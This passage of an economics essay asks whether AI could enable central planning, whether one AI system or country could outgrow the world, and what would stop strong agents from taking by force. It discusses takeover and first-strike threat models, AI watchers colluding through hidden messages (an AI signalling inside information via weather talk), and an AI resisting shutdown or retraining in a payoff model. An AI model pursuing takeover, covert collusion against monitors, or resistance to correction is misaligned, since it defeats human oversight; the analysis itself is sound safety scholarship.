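The model supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests. All the parties end up working together whoever owns the cafés, and ownership affects only how much effort they make beforehand. The model assumes a gain from joint control, so it can't show that a headquarters with all the data would decide better than separate owners. It also rules out deals between the two managers that exclude headquarters, though an economy consists largely of such deals.

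In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, the economist Avi Goldfarb says that knowledge could also move outwards. Much of a franchise's tacit knowledge, such as how to handle marketing and supply chains, is at headquarters. AI could let a restaurant owner forecast demand as well as a chain does, so she might not need the chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this can happen, but they expect central control to win out when the cafés depend heavily on each other. Goldfarb says that his outcome requires wide access to AI, and that they give no specific reason to expect narrow access. The customer-support study fits both views, since the knowledge reached the novices but they didn't own the assistant.

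### Planning a whole economy

Some socialists think that big companies have already shown that planning works. Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski argued in *The People's Republic of Walmart* (2019) that Walmart plans internally on the scale of a national economy. But Walmart can look up what steel or a lorry driver costs outside the company, and planners of a whole economy would have no outside prices.

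The computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell proposed a way to plan without them. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) summarizes their method as planning in physical units, accounting for labour, and balancing the plan by repeated calculation. Suppose people want 100 tons of steel, each ton of steel takes 0.2 tons of coal, and each ton of coal takes 0.1 tons of steel. The 100 tons of steel need 20 tons of coal, which need 2 more tons of steel, which need 0.4 more tons of coal. The totals soon settle at about 102.04 tons of steel and 20.41 tons of coal. Since most products use few others directly, a large computer can do each round of the calculation easily, even with billions of products.

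This method takes what people want as given and has only one recipe for each product, so it can't decide whether to make the steel with coal or with electricity. To choose the best combination of recipes, planners need an optimization method such as the one the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich invented, and that takes far more computing.

Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, estimated how long it would take to compute a plan for the Soviet economy. The economy had about 12 million kinds of product, and a good program could solve a problem with that many variables in minutes. Shalizi generously assumed one second. But a coat in Moscow is no use to someone in Smolensk, so the plan has to treat coats in the two cities as different goods, and a thousand locations bring the number of variables to 12 billion. The guaranteed running time of the best methods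 grew roughly as the number of variables to the power 3.5. A problem a thousand times larger would therefore take about 30 billion times as long, or roughly a thousand years. Calculating only the prices and leaving the rest to buyers and sellers would be just as hard.

Ova points out that theorists have since reduced the power to about 2.37, which would cut Shalizi's thousand years to about five months. Ova estimates that a problem with 10 billion variables would take about six days on a machine that does 10^18 operations a second. These figures are theoretical, and the new method relies on ways of multiplying matrices that nobody uses in practice, but they show that Shalizi's thousand years was never a permanent limit.

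A more lasting difficulty is that many choices are all-or-nothing. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk costs nearly as much empty as full, and an airline can't fly half a plane. No known general method finds the best plan quickly when there are many such choices. Markets don't find it either, as both Ova and Shalizi say, so the comparison is between two approximate solutions. Shalizi describes how a planner might get one by splitting the problem among many processors that ignore most of the connections between their parts. Each processor would then be much like a firm, and the processors could send each other prices. But one owner could own all of them, so the difficulty of the calculation is a reason to divide the work but not the property.

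Fernández Salguero tested planning against markets in a simulated economy with 150 industries and 140 firms. On a scale that combined eleven kinds of harm, including unmet needs and pollution, the planner's average loss was 0.10, compared with 0.31 for an ordinary market and 0.27 for a market with stronger arbitrage. The planner had information about which inputs each industry needed, which the firms in the market didn't use. In a typical run, about 41% of industries had no firm in them. The simulation also set the planner's rights violations to zero. Fernández Salguero lists these problems and concludes that the results don't show planning to be better. Innovation appears only as a penalty, so neither the planner nor the market could discover anything.

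### Asking people what they want

A planner who could solve any optimization problem would still have to decide what to optimize. In Shalizi's example, making more towels means making fewer nappies, so someone has to say how many towels a nappy is worth, and do the same for every other good in every place. Citizens could vote on summaries of rival plans, but officials would have to fill in the details, and those details also depend on what people value.

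An AI planner could ask everyone directly what they need, but Ova argues that the answers would be worthless. If a clinic gets more supplies by claiming a greater need, every clinic will exaggerate, and the planner will learn nothing from the claims. The planner could make clinics give something up to claim more, but then it would have reinvented prices. People also often don't know what they want until they have to choose with limited money.

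The planner could instead learn from records of what people bought, as online shops already do. Ova replies that these records come from a market, and that if the planner abolished the market, it would get no new data and have to rely on records that were going out of date. This is a good argument against rationing everything but a poor one against a single producer, because the planner could own every factory and still sell the goods to people with wages to spend. This is close to Lange's scheme, which Ova's theory doesn't count as a replacement for prices. So even if people reveal their preferences only by choosing, the planner would have to let them choose what to buy but could still own every shop.

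Producers pose a similar problem. Shalizi says that people will lie to planners about what their factories can do, and that mathematics has no good remedy. Replacing those people with copies of the planner might solve the problem, since copies that shared its goals would have no reason to lie.

Buyers and sellers in a market also hide things from each other. Suppose the owner of a pump would accept $50 for it and a buyer would pay $60, but neither knows the other's figure. If the owner holds out for $65, they miss a trade that would have benefited both. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, in general, no set of rules can always prevent this if both sides are free to refuse and nobody subsidizes the deal. Ova cites the theorem against planners. But a planner who can force people to take part removes their freedom to refuse, which is one of the theorem's conditions, so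 the theorem describes a limit of voluntary exchange at least as much as a limit of planning.

### Knowledge that nobody has yet

A machine cannot copy a discovery that nobody has made, so a central system would need some substitute for competition. It could try many ideas at once and replace the ones that fail. In Economy of Minds, an experiment in which AI agents paid each other, this helped far more than the auction did.

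But a single owner may find it hard to drop failures. Suppose a project has already cost $10 million and is going badly. Finishing it would cost another $5 million and bring in $7 million. The project was a bad investment, but finishing it now makes sense. People who expect the centre to rescue failing projects will propose bad ones. Ova takes this problem from the Hungarian economist János Kornai, who called it the soft budget constraint and used it to explain why socialist firms wasted so much. An AI planner could commit itself to abandoning failing projects. It might not need to if the managers were its own copies, since they would have nothing to gain from proposing a bad project.

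The copies could still make honest mistakes. If a planner wrongly believes that an approach to making batteries is hopeless, it will neglect that approach everywhere, whereas a few of a thousand independent investors may back it. A planner that understood this could set aside resources for ideas it thought were wrong, but its mistaken beliefs would still influence how much it spent and which ideas it chose. This is a good reason to keep some independent judgment in the system, though it doesn't show how much is enough.

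Many separate users of AI won't necessarily discover more. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* models people who add a little to shared knowledge when they work out what suits their own situation. As MIT's summary explains, an AI agent that recommends a particular investment to each person gives everyone less reason to study investing, so shared knowledge shrinks. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (2026) finds that better trading AI can make prices less informative about newly discovered facts, even as it makes prices more useful to people who can't analyse public records well. Prices can also reduce the private benefit of further computation. The first model concerns human learning, so it matters less if AI systems do the research themselves. But neither result supports the idea that a market automatically produces as much knowledge as it uses.

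### Predicting people who can predict

AI might let a planner understand today's economy, but other people will have AI too. A retailer might set its prices according to what it expects its rivals' models to do, and a company's AI might look for gaps in each new rule the planner made. So the economy would become harder to predict as the planner got better at predicting. Hayek made a related argument in *The Sensory Order* (1952), that no mind can fully explain something as complex as itself. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also briefly allow that even contracts among machines would leave gaps, partly because the machines would add to the situations a contract had to cover.

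Suppose the only way to find out what another party's program will decide is to run it. The planner's ability to predict everyone else, and so whether this argument works, then depends roughly on how its computing power compares with theirs.

| Planner's share of all computing power | Planner's computing power for each unit that others have |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 99 |

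With 10% of the world's computing power, the planner could reproduce at most a ninth of everyone else's computation, even if it did nothing else. That limit would stay the same if all computers became a thousand times faster, so progress in AI doesn't help the planner unless its share of computing power grows. With 99%, it could reproduce everyone else's computation using about 1% of its own power.

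A planner can usually get by with much less than an exact prediction. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite an estimate that a human brain does about 10^15 operations a second. If that is right, simulating eight billion people would take eight million of the machines in Ova's example. But a supermarket forecasts bread sales without simulating anyone's brain, because the differences between customers mostly average out.

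They don't average out when people react to the planner. If customs officers search the ports where they expect smugglers, smugglers who can predict the searches will use other ports. When the two sides are about equally good at predicting, the officers may do best to choose ports at random. The same problem arises with taxes, price controls and any other rule that well-equipped people want to get around.

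A planner could avoid some of this by giving people fewer choices. A prison governor knows where the prisoners will be at midnight without having to model their minds. But people with fewer choices also solve fewer problems. If others held half the world's computing power, a planner would have to either overrule them, wasting a great deal of thinking, or let them use that power in ways it couldn't fully predict. This seems to me the best remaining version of Hayek's case against central direction.

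The argument largely fails if one system has nearly all the computing power. That system could predict the others and would lose little by overruling them. It also wouldn't have to predict its own copies in the same way, because it could give them a shared plan. The argument assumes that computing power is dispersed, so it can't show that it will stay that way.

So local and tacit knowledge was an obstacle mainly because people are poor at reporting what they know and offices are poor at using the reports. Machines are already removing both limits. Hayek's other reasons for doubting central planning come from the problem itself. People with their own interests hide what they know, and equally capable rivals can't fully predict each other, but these facts matter only while such people and rivals exist. Any planner would also face wants that people reveal only by choosing and discoveries that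 nobody has made yet, though a single owner could partly overcome these obstacles by keeping its shops open and trying many approaches at once.

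## Could one AI system outgrow the rest of the world?

Hayek's best remaining argument against central direction works only while many parties own computing power, and the persistence claim has a similar weakness. Duettmann, Miller and Peterson expect AI systems to respect voluntary exchange as long as each is small compared with all the others combined. A system that produced more than everyone else combined could do without their cooperation. People who think about AI have disagreed since at least 2008 about whether any system could get that large.

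### The FOOM debate

That year Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the point at length on the blog Overcoming Bias, and Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute later published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky expected "a fast, local increase in capability", which he nicknamed FOOM. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes a definition in which "fast" means weeks or hours, and the resulting system would be "way the hell smarter than anything else around" and could soon deliver technology that would take humans decades to develop.

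Hanson agreed that AI would help improve AI, but he doubted that the gains would stay with one team. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes his view of progress as a long chain of inventions by many people, in which gears make the steam engine possible and the steam engine makes the railway possible. On this view, better AI also takes many separate improvements, and no team finds more than a small share of them. Teams sell and leak their findings and copy each other's, so a team that kept to itself would fall behind. Growth might become very fast, but it would speed up across the whole economy.

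Yudkowsky replied that past growth is a poor guide because human brains hardly changed while inventions accumulated, whereas a program that improves its own design also becomes better at inventing. He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. As long as each neutron led to less than one more on average, the reaction died away. The team kept adding uranium and graphite until the average reached about 1.0006, and then the reaction grew by itself. A project that crossed such a threshold a month before its rivals might be too far ahead to catch by the time they crossed it.

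The answer therefore depends partly on whether progress comes in a few large steps or many small ones. Some evidence comes from a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements together made the training 33 times faster, or about 4% each. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that people spent roughly 16 hours on each 1% gain, mostly on ideas that failed. It then let six AI models work on the same task, with up to $10,000 to spend, and their contributions were small. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to a robot that helps pick apples but so far reaches only the low-hanging ones.

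This looks like the world Hanson describes, at least for now. But many small improvements could all come from one inventor. If one system learned to find all 82 by itself, in private and within a day, the small size of each step would no longer protect its rivals.

Yudkowsky later wrote that he hadn't expected systems with such simple designs to become so general, or to improve so fast just from more computing power. He concluded that large gains could come quickly without any self-improvement. This supports his view that the gains would be fast, but does little to show that they would be local, since anyone with enough chips can use a simple design.

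### How a lead grows

The debate about a single dominant system is partly about growth rates. Suppose that one actor produces 20% of the world's output and grows 30% a year, while everyone else grows 10%. After *t* years, the ratio of the actor's output to everyone else's is

(0.2/0.8) × (1.3/1.1)^*t*.

The ratio reaches 1 when *t* = ln 4 / ln(1.3/1.1), which is about 8.3 years. Starting smaller only delays this. An actor with 2% of output and the same growth rates would take about 23 years to reach half.

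If everyone grows at the same rate, the actor's share stays at 20%, however fast that rate is. If the rest of the world catches up with the leader's methods after three years, the leader keeps the share it has gained but gains no more.

| Years | Leader's share if its growth advantage lasts | Leader's share if the advantage ends after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 29% | 29% |
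| 10 | 57% | 29% |
| 20 | 88% | 29% |

So to outgrow everyone else, an actor needs a growth advantage that is very large or lasts a long time. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson describes how this could happen even if the leader does nothing its rivals don't do. Today a richer economy can't manufacture more workers. Once AI and robots can do all the work, it can invest its output in more of them, which increases its output further. Growth then speeds up as the economy gets bigger, and the biggest economy grows fastest.

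Suppose there are eight countries, one with an output of 30 and seven with 10 each, and that each country's annual growth rate, in per cent, equals its output. The leader initially grows at 30% a year and the others at 10%. After three years the leader's output is 300 and the others have about 14 each, so the leader's share has risen from 30% to 75%. Three months later it is about 92%. The formula gives the leader infinite output soon afterwards. Physical limits would prevent that, but the leader could still dwarf the others before reaching those limits.

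Davidson thinks the economy would eventually have to double every couple of years for one country to end up with nearly everything. He finds it plausible that the economy could double in weeks at the limits of technology. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth nearly that much.

The Industrial Revolution is a mixed precedent. Hanson stressed that it was gradual, and many countries eventually copied it. But Davidson notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) treats the period as a possible model for AI, because the industrializing countries pulled away from the rest. Some gaps never closed. Britain's income per head was about 5 times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times as high now.

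### What trade and imitation do to a lead

Trade changes the result in the eight-country example. If the seven smaller countries trade freely and grow as one economy of 70, they initially grow at 70% a year. After one year they have 233 and the former leader has 43, so its share falls from 30% to about 16%. Davidson concludes that a country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the others.

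The United States produces about 25% of world output. If AI raised its output relative to everyone else's as much as industrialization raised Britain's, its share would be about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half. That should worry defenders of the decentralized order, because a dominant group could form through voluntary trade among its members, without using force against anyone outside.

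No country can make everything it needs, and without foreign suppliers the United States would have trouble making advanced chips. Davidson doesn't think this dependence would stop a leading country from outgrowing the rest. If cutting off trade reduced every country's output to a third, a country with 60% of the total would still have 60%. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get terms that preserved its lead. If its economy doubled every few months, it would soon make up a temporary loss of output.

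He takes imitation more seriously. A leader has to discover new technology, whereas followers can copy it, which is how Japan and later China grew faster than the United States for decades. Sharing knowledge between AIs of different designs has turned out to be fairly easy, though Yudkowsky doubted in the debate that it would be. Davidson notes that when a company sells access to its AI, others can train their own models on its output. Even OpenAI's announcement of o1 made similar systems easier to build, since it included a graph showing how results improved as the model spent more computation on an answer.

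Trade also spreads a lead, even without espionage. Suppose American companies have the best AI. Most of the world's factories and workers are elsewhere, so the companies would earn a lot by having their AI tell workers in Germany how to build better robots in German factories. The robots would be in Germany, and if several American companies competed for this business, the Germans might keep most of the gain. To prevent this, the US government would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales.

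Davidson tentatively thinks the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is a US-led bloc extending its present limits on chip exports to authoritarian countries, and he also considers a small group seizing power. He is unsure whether anyone will make the effort. Imitation might also get harder without it, because an automated laboratory would have few employees who could leak its secrets or take them to a competitor.

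Parties have a reason to hesitate before joining a dominant bloc, because if 51 of 100 equal parties outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. This resembles the argument that voluntary cooperation lasts because everyone fears the precedent that violating it would set. Davidson doubts that this fear would be enough, because a shared ideology might hold the 51 together and a single country could forbid its regions to split off.

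Growth on Earth would also slow as technology approached its limits, and other countries could then catch up. But less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that had 90% of world output for a few years could use that time to claim most of the solar system's energy, which would make its lead permanent.

### Who is ahead now

The companies that build AI are much closer together than this. The research institute Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen other models then led in turn up to June 2026. Their median time in the lead was about seven weeks, and none led for 100 days.

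The leading company changed less often than the leading model. Three of the five longest leads after GPT-4's ended when OpenAI replaced its own model, and OpenAI led for 194 days in a row with o1-mini and then o1. However, Epoch AI counts any increase in the score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had passed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by one point, but in a later version of Epoch AI's table GPT-5.5 Pro is ahead by 0.3.

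Other measures also show close competition. In March 2026, models from four companies were within 25 points of each other on a leaderboard that ranks them by human votes, according to Stanford HAI (2026). With a gap that small, voters should prefer the top model to the fourth only about 53% of the time.

Epoch AI also found that the best models anyone can download and run were four months behind the best closed models on average between January and May 2026, compared with three months in its earlier study. Under a stricter definition of catching up, the lag was six months. Every model that has led the index since 2023 came from the United States, and Chinese models were seven months behind on average, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

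These numbers support Hanson's view, since many organizations have kept up with the leader and imitation has been quick. But an index of published models misses any that companies use only privately. Epoch AI warns that the leading companies don't always release their most capable models, and that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones. Both problems probably make the gaps look smaller than they are. A company that pulled away by automating its own research would have good reasons not to sell the model doing that research.

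### Whether AI research feeds on itself

Drexler expected AI services to automate AI research, and the companies say this is under way. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, notes that AI systems could rerun a published paper's code and reproduce its results about 20% of the time in 2024, and nearly always fifteen months later. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* adds that the people reviewing the code have become the bottleneck. Amdahl's formula describes this limit, which means five times as much code doesn't bring the next model five times sooner.

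OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power that goes to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Researchers presumably wouldn't spend this much if the agents were useless, but neither figure measures the results.

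Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to work out whether this feedback is strong enough to keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps find better algorithms. But further improvements also get harder to find. In their model the acceleration sustains itself if

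*r* × *p* × *c* > 1.

Here *r* is how much algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling every year, so *r* is about 1. A model gains *c* points on Epoch AI's index when algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient, and *c* is about 6.5. The last variable, *p*, is the proportional gain in research effort from each extra point, and it has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

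Nobody has measured *p* properly. Cunningham and colleagues estimated it roughly by comparing two Anthropic models released 15 months apart, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, whose scores differ by 16 points. Early in that period it wasn't clear that AI helped programmers at all, but by 2026 Anthropic's staff thought it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain, and Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate.

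With 9%, the product is a little under 0.6. In Yudkowsky's reactor, each neutron would lead to a bit more than half of another. If the product stayed at that level, the feedback would make algorithms improve more than twice as fast as they would from growing research budgets alone, but it could not replace the growing budgets.

It probably won't stay there, because *p* seems to be rising. The estimate is an average over more than a year, and the latest models may add more per point than the earlier ones did. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's co-authors wrote that they couldn't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar threshold, and warns that AI progress can pass it before anyone sees an acceleration. Progress can also be rapid without passing the threshold, so its recent speed doesn't show whether it has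 done so.

Several things could stop an acceleration after it had begun. Suppose two jobs each take half the computing power needed to train a model, and AI makes one of them a hundred times more efficient. The total falls by only about half, and further gains have to come from the job that AI can't improve. Some of the best algorithms also help only in very large training runs, so a company that found them would still have to wait for more chips. The need for chips is the most important obstacle to one system pulling away alone, because other companies make the chips and somebody has to pay for them. It also protects the few companies that already have the most chips from everyone else.

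Cheaper research labour could help a leading company pull further ahead or help smaller ones catch up. The Decoder describes an Anthropic scenario in which 100 people do the work of 10,000 or more. That would let a small company challenge a large one, as long as it could get enough computing power and the large company was willing to sell it the AI.

### When a short lag becomes a large gap

A four-month lag can mean a small or large gap, depending on how fast the leader is improving. Suppose ten companies are all four months behind the leader, and the amount of useful work each company's AI can do keeps doubling at a steady rate.

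| Time to double | Each follower, compared with the leader | Leader's share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 79% | 11% |
| 4 months | 50% | 17% |
| 1 month | 6% | 62% |

The followers copy just as quickly in all three cases, but in the last case the leader outweighs all ten of them combined. Cunningham and colleagues likewise warn that a small difference in skill between companies could turn into a large difference in power. So despite the evidence that followers stay close, the persistence claim could fail under a strong acceleration unless imitation speeds up as much as research does. It might, since AI can help people copy as well as invent, but the open models' lag has recently grown a little.

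Useful work on a computer is also not the same as output. Davidson considers whether one company could outgrow the world. A company is closer to a single AI system than a country is, and it could keep its technology to itself more easily. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then it would have to use that AI to build factories and robots before a rival caught up, while persuading its government not to interfere. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital. If the company acquired $1 trillion of physical capital and its machines could double their own number every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months.

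He thinks this is unlikely but "strikingly plausible", and he later raised his estimate because AI might improve a great deal before it starts building. He had expected physical capital to double about once a year soon after AI matches people at all work. At that rate, $1 trillion would take more than eight years to grow to $400 trillion, even if the rest of the world built nothing. By comparison, no company stayed at the top of Epoch AI's index for a full year between March 2023 and June 2026.

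## What would stop the strongest agents from taking instead of trading?

Force can become tempting to an agent once it expects to end up with more by fighting than it already has. This can happen well before the agent could outgrow everyone else peacefully, as a company whose machines doubled every month might.

Suppose two parties want the same thing, such as a region's factories and computers, with a total value of 1. If one of them attacks, it wins with probability *p*. The fighting destroys a fraction *d* of the total, and the winner takes the rest. On average, attacking is worth

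*p*(1 − *d*).

An agent gains by attacking, on average, if its chance of winning times the fraction of resources that survives the fight is more than the share it already holds. With a 70% chance of winning and 20% of resources destroyed, attacking is worth 0.56 of the original total, so an agent that holds 0.4 would gain. The table gives the value for other cases.

| Chance of winning | 20% destroyed | 50% destroyed | 80% destroyed |
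|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 70% | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| 95% | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.19 |

An agent whose chance of winning a war is no greater than its share of the wealth can't expect to gain by fighting, because fighting always destroys something. So force mainly tempts agents whose chance of winning is greater than their share. The extreme case would be an AI system that could win a war but legally owned nothing.

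A party that would gain from a war can usually gain more by threatening one. In the first example, the weaker side has a 30% chance of winning the remaining 0.8, so war is worth 0.24 to it. Any settlement that gives the stronger side between 0.56 and 0.76 is therefore better than war for both. The weaker side would sign, even though its share would fall from 0.6 to at most 0.44. Because the settlement leaves it better off than war would but worse off than before, the settlement reflects power more than consent. An order could stay peaceful through such settlements and still fail the alignment claim.

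### Why bargaining can still fail

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why wars happen if a settlement like this nearly always exists. Some wars result from poor judgment or from leaders who don't suffer the consequences themselves, but Fearon wanted to know why rational leaders would fight. He found two main reasons.

One reason bargaining can fail is that each side knows things about its own strength that it can't credibly reveal. Before the war of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and a plan to exploit their weaknesses. Russia refused Japan's repeated offers of compromise. Japan couldn't change Russia's mind, because Russia had no reason to believe boasts and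 explaining the plan would have ruined it. An AI system that had found a flaw in everyone else's software would have the same problem, because it couldn't prove its strength without letting the others repair the flaw.

The other reason is that the parties may be unable to commit to a deal. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise. Repeated dealings don't help, because whoever is killed can't retaliate.

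This problem between states or AI systems depends on how much it helps to strike first. Suppose an agent wins 85% of the time if it attacks first and 55% of the time if its rival does, with 20% destruction as before. To stay peaceful, the agent needs at least 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 of the total. The rival wins 45% of the time if it attacks first, so it needs at least 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.36. These shares add up to 1.04, so no division can satisfy both. In general, peace becomes impossible when striking first raises an agent's chance of winning by more than *d*/(1 − *d*), which here is 25 percentage points.

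Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often caused wars by themselves. European leaders in 1914 greatly overrated the advantage of attacking, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons for years. He thinks first-strike advantages mostly make it easier for other problems to cause a war, because they leave fewer settlements that both sides would keep. The advantage might be larger in computer attacks, since a secret flaw is useless to the attacker once the victim has fixed it.

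### Striking before the takeover

A party that is growing stronger creates a different commitment problem. Suppose an AI developer would win a fight against its rivals 30% of the time today but 90% of the time next year. If the rivals attack now, they can expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of everything from then on. If they wait, the developer will have to offer them only 0.08, which is all they could then expect from a war. Even keeping everything for the intervening year wouldn't make up for the later loss unless they cared very little about the future. The developer would promise better terms to avoid an attack, but next year nothing would make it keep the promise.

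Like the declining power Fearon describes, the rivals in this example fear the peace they will have to accept, not an attack by the developer. German leaders ran serious risks in 1914 partly because Russia's army was growing. The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

Duettmann, Miller and Peterson also warn that an expected takeover invites a first strike. In their chapter on AI, they point out that several countries can launch nuclear weapons, and argue that a race to build AGI first would recreate the dangers of the Cold War. They treat the danger of a first strike as one case of a more general rule, that people with a stake in the present order will oppose whatever threatens it. *Will Competition Over Advanced AI Lead to War*, which applies Fearon's two mechanisms to the race for superintelligence, also finds a significant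 risk of pre-emptive war.

History suggests the risk is real but far from certain. The United States was the only nuclear power until 1949 and expected the Soviet Union to catch up, but it didn't attack. Erik Gartzke argued in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why a particular dispute turned violent is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

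A rising power can also reduce the danger by giving away part of its new strength. In the old European balance of power, a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too, which left them less reason to attack. An AI developer could similarly share its models or let rivals control some of its chips. This would also meet the persistence claim's requirement that no party become too large. But developers have strong commercial reasons not to do it, and they would have to start while they still had something to fear from rivals.

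### The cost of staying armed

These examples treat the odds of winning as fixed, but parties can improve them by buying weapons. The economist Jack Hirshleifer studied what happens when each party divides its resources between producing things and fighting over the total. Suppose one party has 60 units, another has 40, and each party's share of the product equals its share of the weapons. Each does best by spending 25 units on weapons. This leaves 50 units for production, and each party gets half of the product, or 25 units. Without the struggle, they would have had 60 and 40.

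Hirshleifer's "paradox of power" is that the poorer side in a conflict gains relative to the richer one, because it produces less, gives up less by fighting, and so tries harder. This offers some hope if one AI system becomes richer than everyone else, since the others could still force it to use a lot of its resources to attack them. But he also found that the paradox disappears when conflict is decisive enough, meaning that a small advantage in strength almost guarantees victory. *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995) argues that a balance among independent powers is stable only if conflict isn't too decisive and everyone has enough to live on.

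So it matters a great deal whether AI makes conflict more decisive. A weapon that disabled all of a rival's computers at once would make it much more decisive, while defences that took few resources would make it less so. The example also shows that a balance of power can be wasteful even if it lasts, since half of the resources go into weapons that only cancel each other out.

### Watchers, locks and constitutions

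Duettmann, Miller and Peterson want to make conflict less decisive and takeovers harder. They propose three main safeguards.

The first proposal is an "active shield" of many watchers who also watch one another, meant to protect people from physical attack. If AI systems control machines that can do harm, those machines should be positioned to keep each other in check. No single watcher then has to be trustworthy, because the others would notice if it prepared an attack. Sam Altman of OpenAI has similarly argued that many AIs working together would stop the occasional bad one. Watching also reduces the first of Fearon's two problems, because parties who know each other's strength are less likely to misjudge how a war would go. For AI developers, Foresight Institute suggests a system that lets outside evaluators test a model and see the results without learning how the model works.

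But the watchers could conspire by passing hidden messages. Foresight Institute describes a study by de Witt and colleagues in which an AI had inside information about Microsoft that it wasn't supposed to disclose, but it was allowed to talk about the weather. When asked about investing in Microsoft, it mentioned clouds on the horizon. People noticed nothing odd, but another AI worked out the warning. Watchers that share a design could be especially good at passing such messages. Watchers also need the power to act on what they see. In the simulated mathematics conference that Genewein and colleagues describe, some agents noticed the cheating and objected, but couldn't stop it.

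The second safeguard is computer security that doesn't depend on how intelligent the attacker is. In most security today, the cleverer side tends to win. But a program can be mathematically proven to follow certain rules, and an attacker can't invalidate a correct proof by being more intelligent. The designers of seL4, the kernel that Foresight Institute compares to civilization, have proved such properties of their code. If everyone used systems like this, a superhuman agent might have no better chance of breaking in than a mediocre one.

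This is probably the most promising of the three, because it directly addresses the advantage a superhuman agent would have. However, a proof covers only what people thought to include. It may assume that the chip works as described, and an attacker can look for ways the chip doesn't, or persuade or bribe someone who has a password. Most of the world's software has no such proofs, and replacing it would take a long time, during which a capable attacker would have the advantage.

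The third safeguard is constitutional checks and balances. Foresight Institute quotes James Madison's view that a government must first be able to control the governed and then be obliged to control itself. In its reading, Madison saw large human institutions as a kind of superintelligence and was terrified that their values would differ from those of ordinary people. Checks and balances make government slower and less efficient, which Foresight Institute considers an acceptable tradeoff with AI too. It also recommends studying Switzerland, the Dutch United Provinces and other federations.

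The American system of checks and balances has lasted well, though it didn't prevent a civil war. It may be a poor guide to AI because the people it restrains have roughly equal abilities. A president isn't vastly more intelligent than the senators and can't fill the courts with copies of himself. Checks and balances among AI systems would work only while the systems stayed roughly comparable, so they could help preserve a balance of power but couldn't create one.

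### Giving AI systems something to lose

The law could also change what AI systems gain from peace. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026, Virginia Law Review) proposes giving AGIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as companies already can.

Salib and Goldstein start from current law, which treats an AI as its developer's property. A developer will want to switch off or retrain a system whose goals only partly match the developer's. A system that understands this has a reason to resist, which gives people a further reason to shut it down. The threat of punishment doesn't deter it further, because it already expects to be switched off or retrained. Salib and Goldstein model this conflict with made-up payoffs.

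| | People attack the AI | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI attacks people** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **The AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The two sides face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000, although peace would give them 3,000.

Salib and Goldstein show that a law against deleting AI systems would be a fragile solution. Suppose it raised the AI's payoff for obeying people who exploit it from 0 to 1,500, and lowered people's payoff from 5,000 to 3,500. The AI would then rather obey than fight, and people would rather exploit it than leave it alone. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such law could work, because the AI would need more than 1,000 to obey and people would need more than 3,000 to keep to the arrangement, which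 together exceed 3,999. Every gain for the AI would also be a loss for people, so the AI would have reason to expect them to repeal the law.

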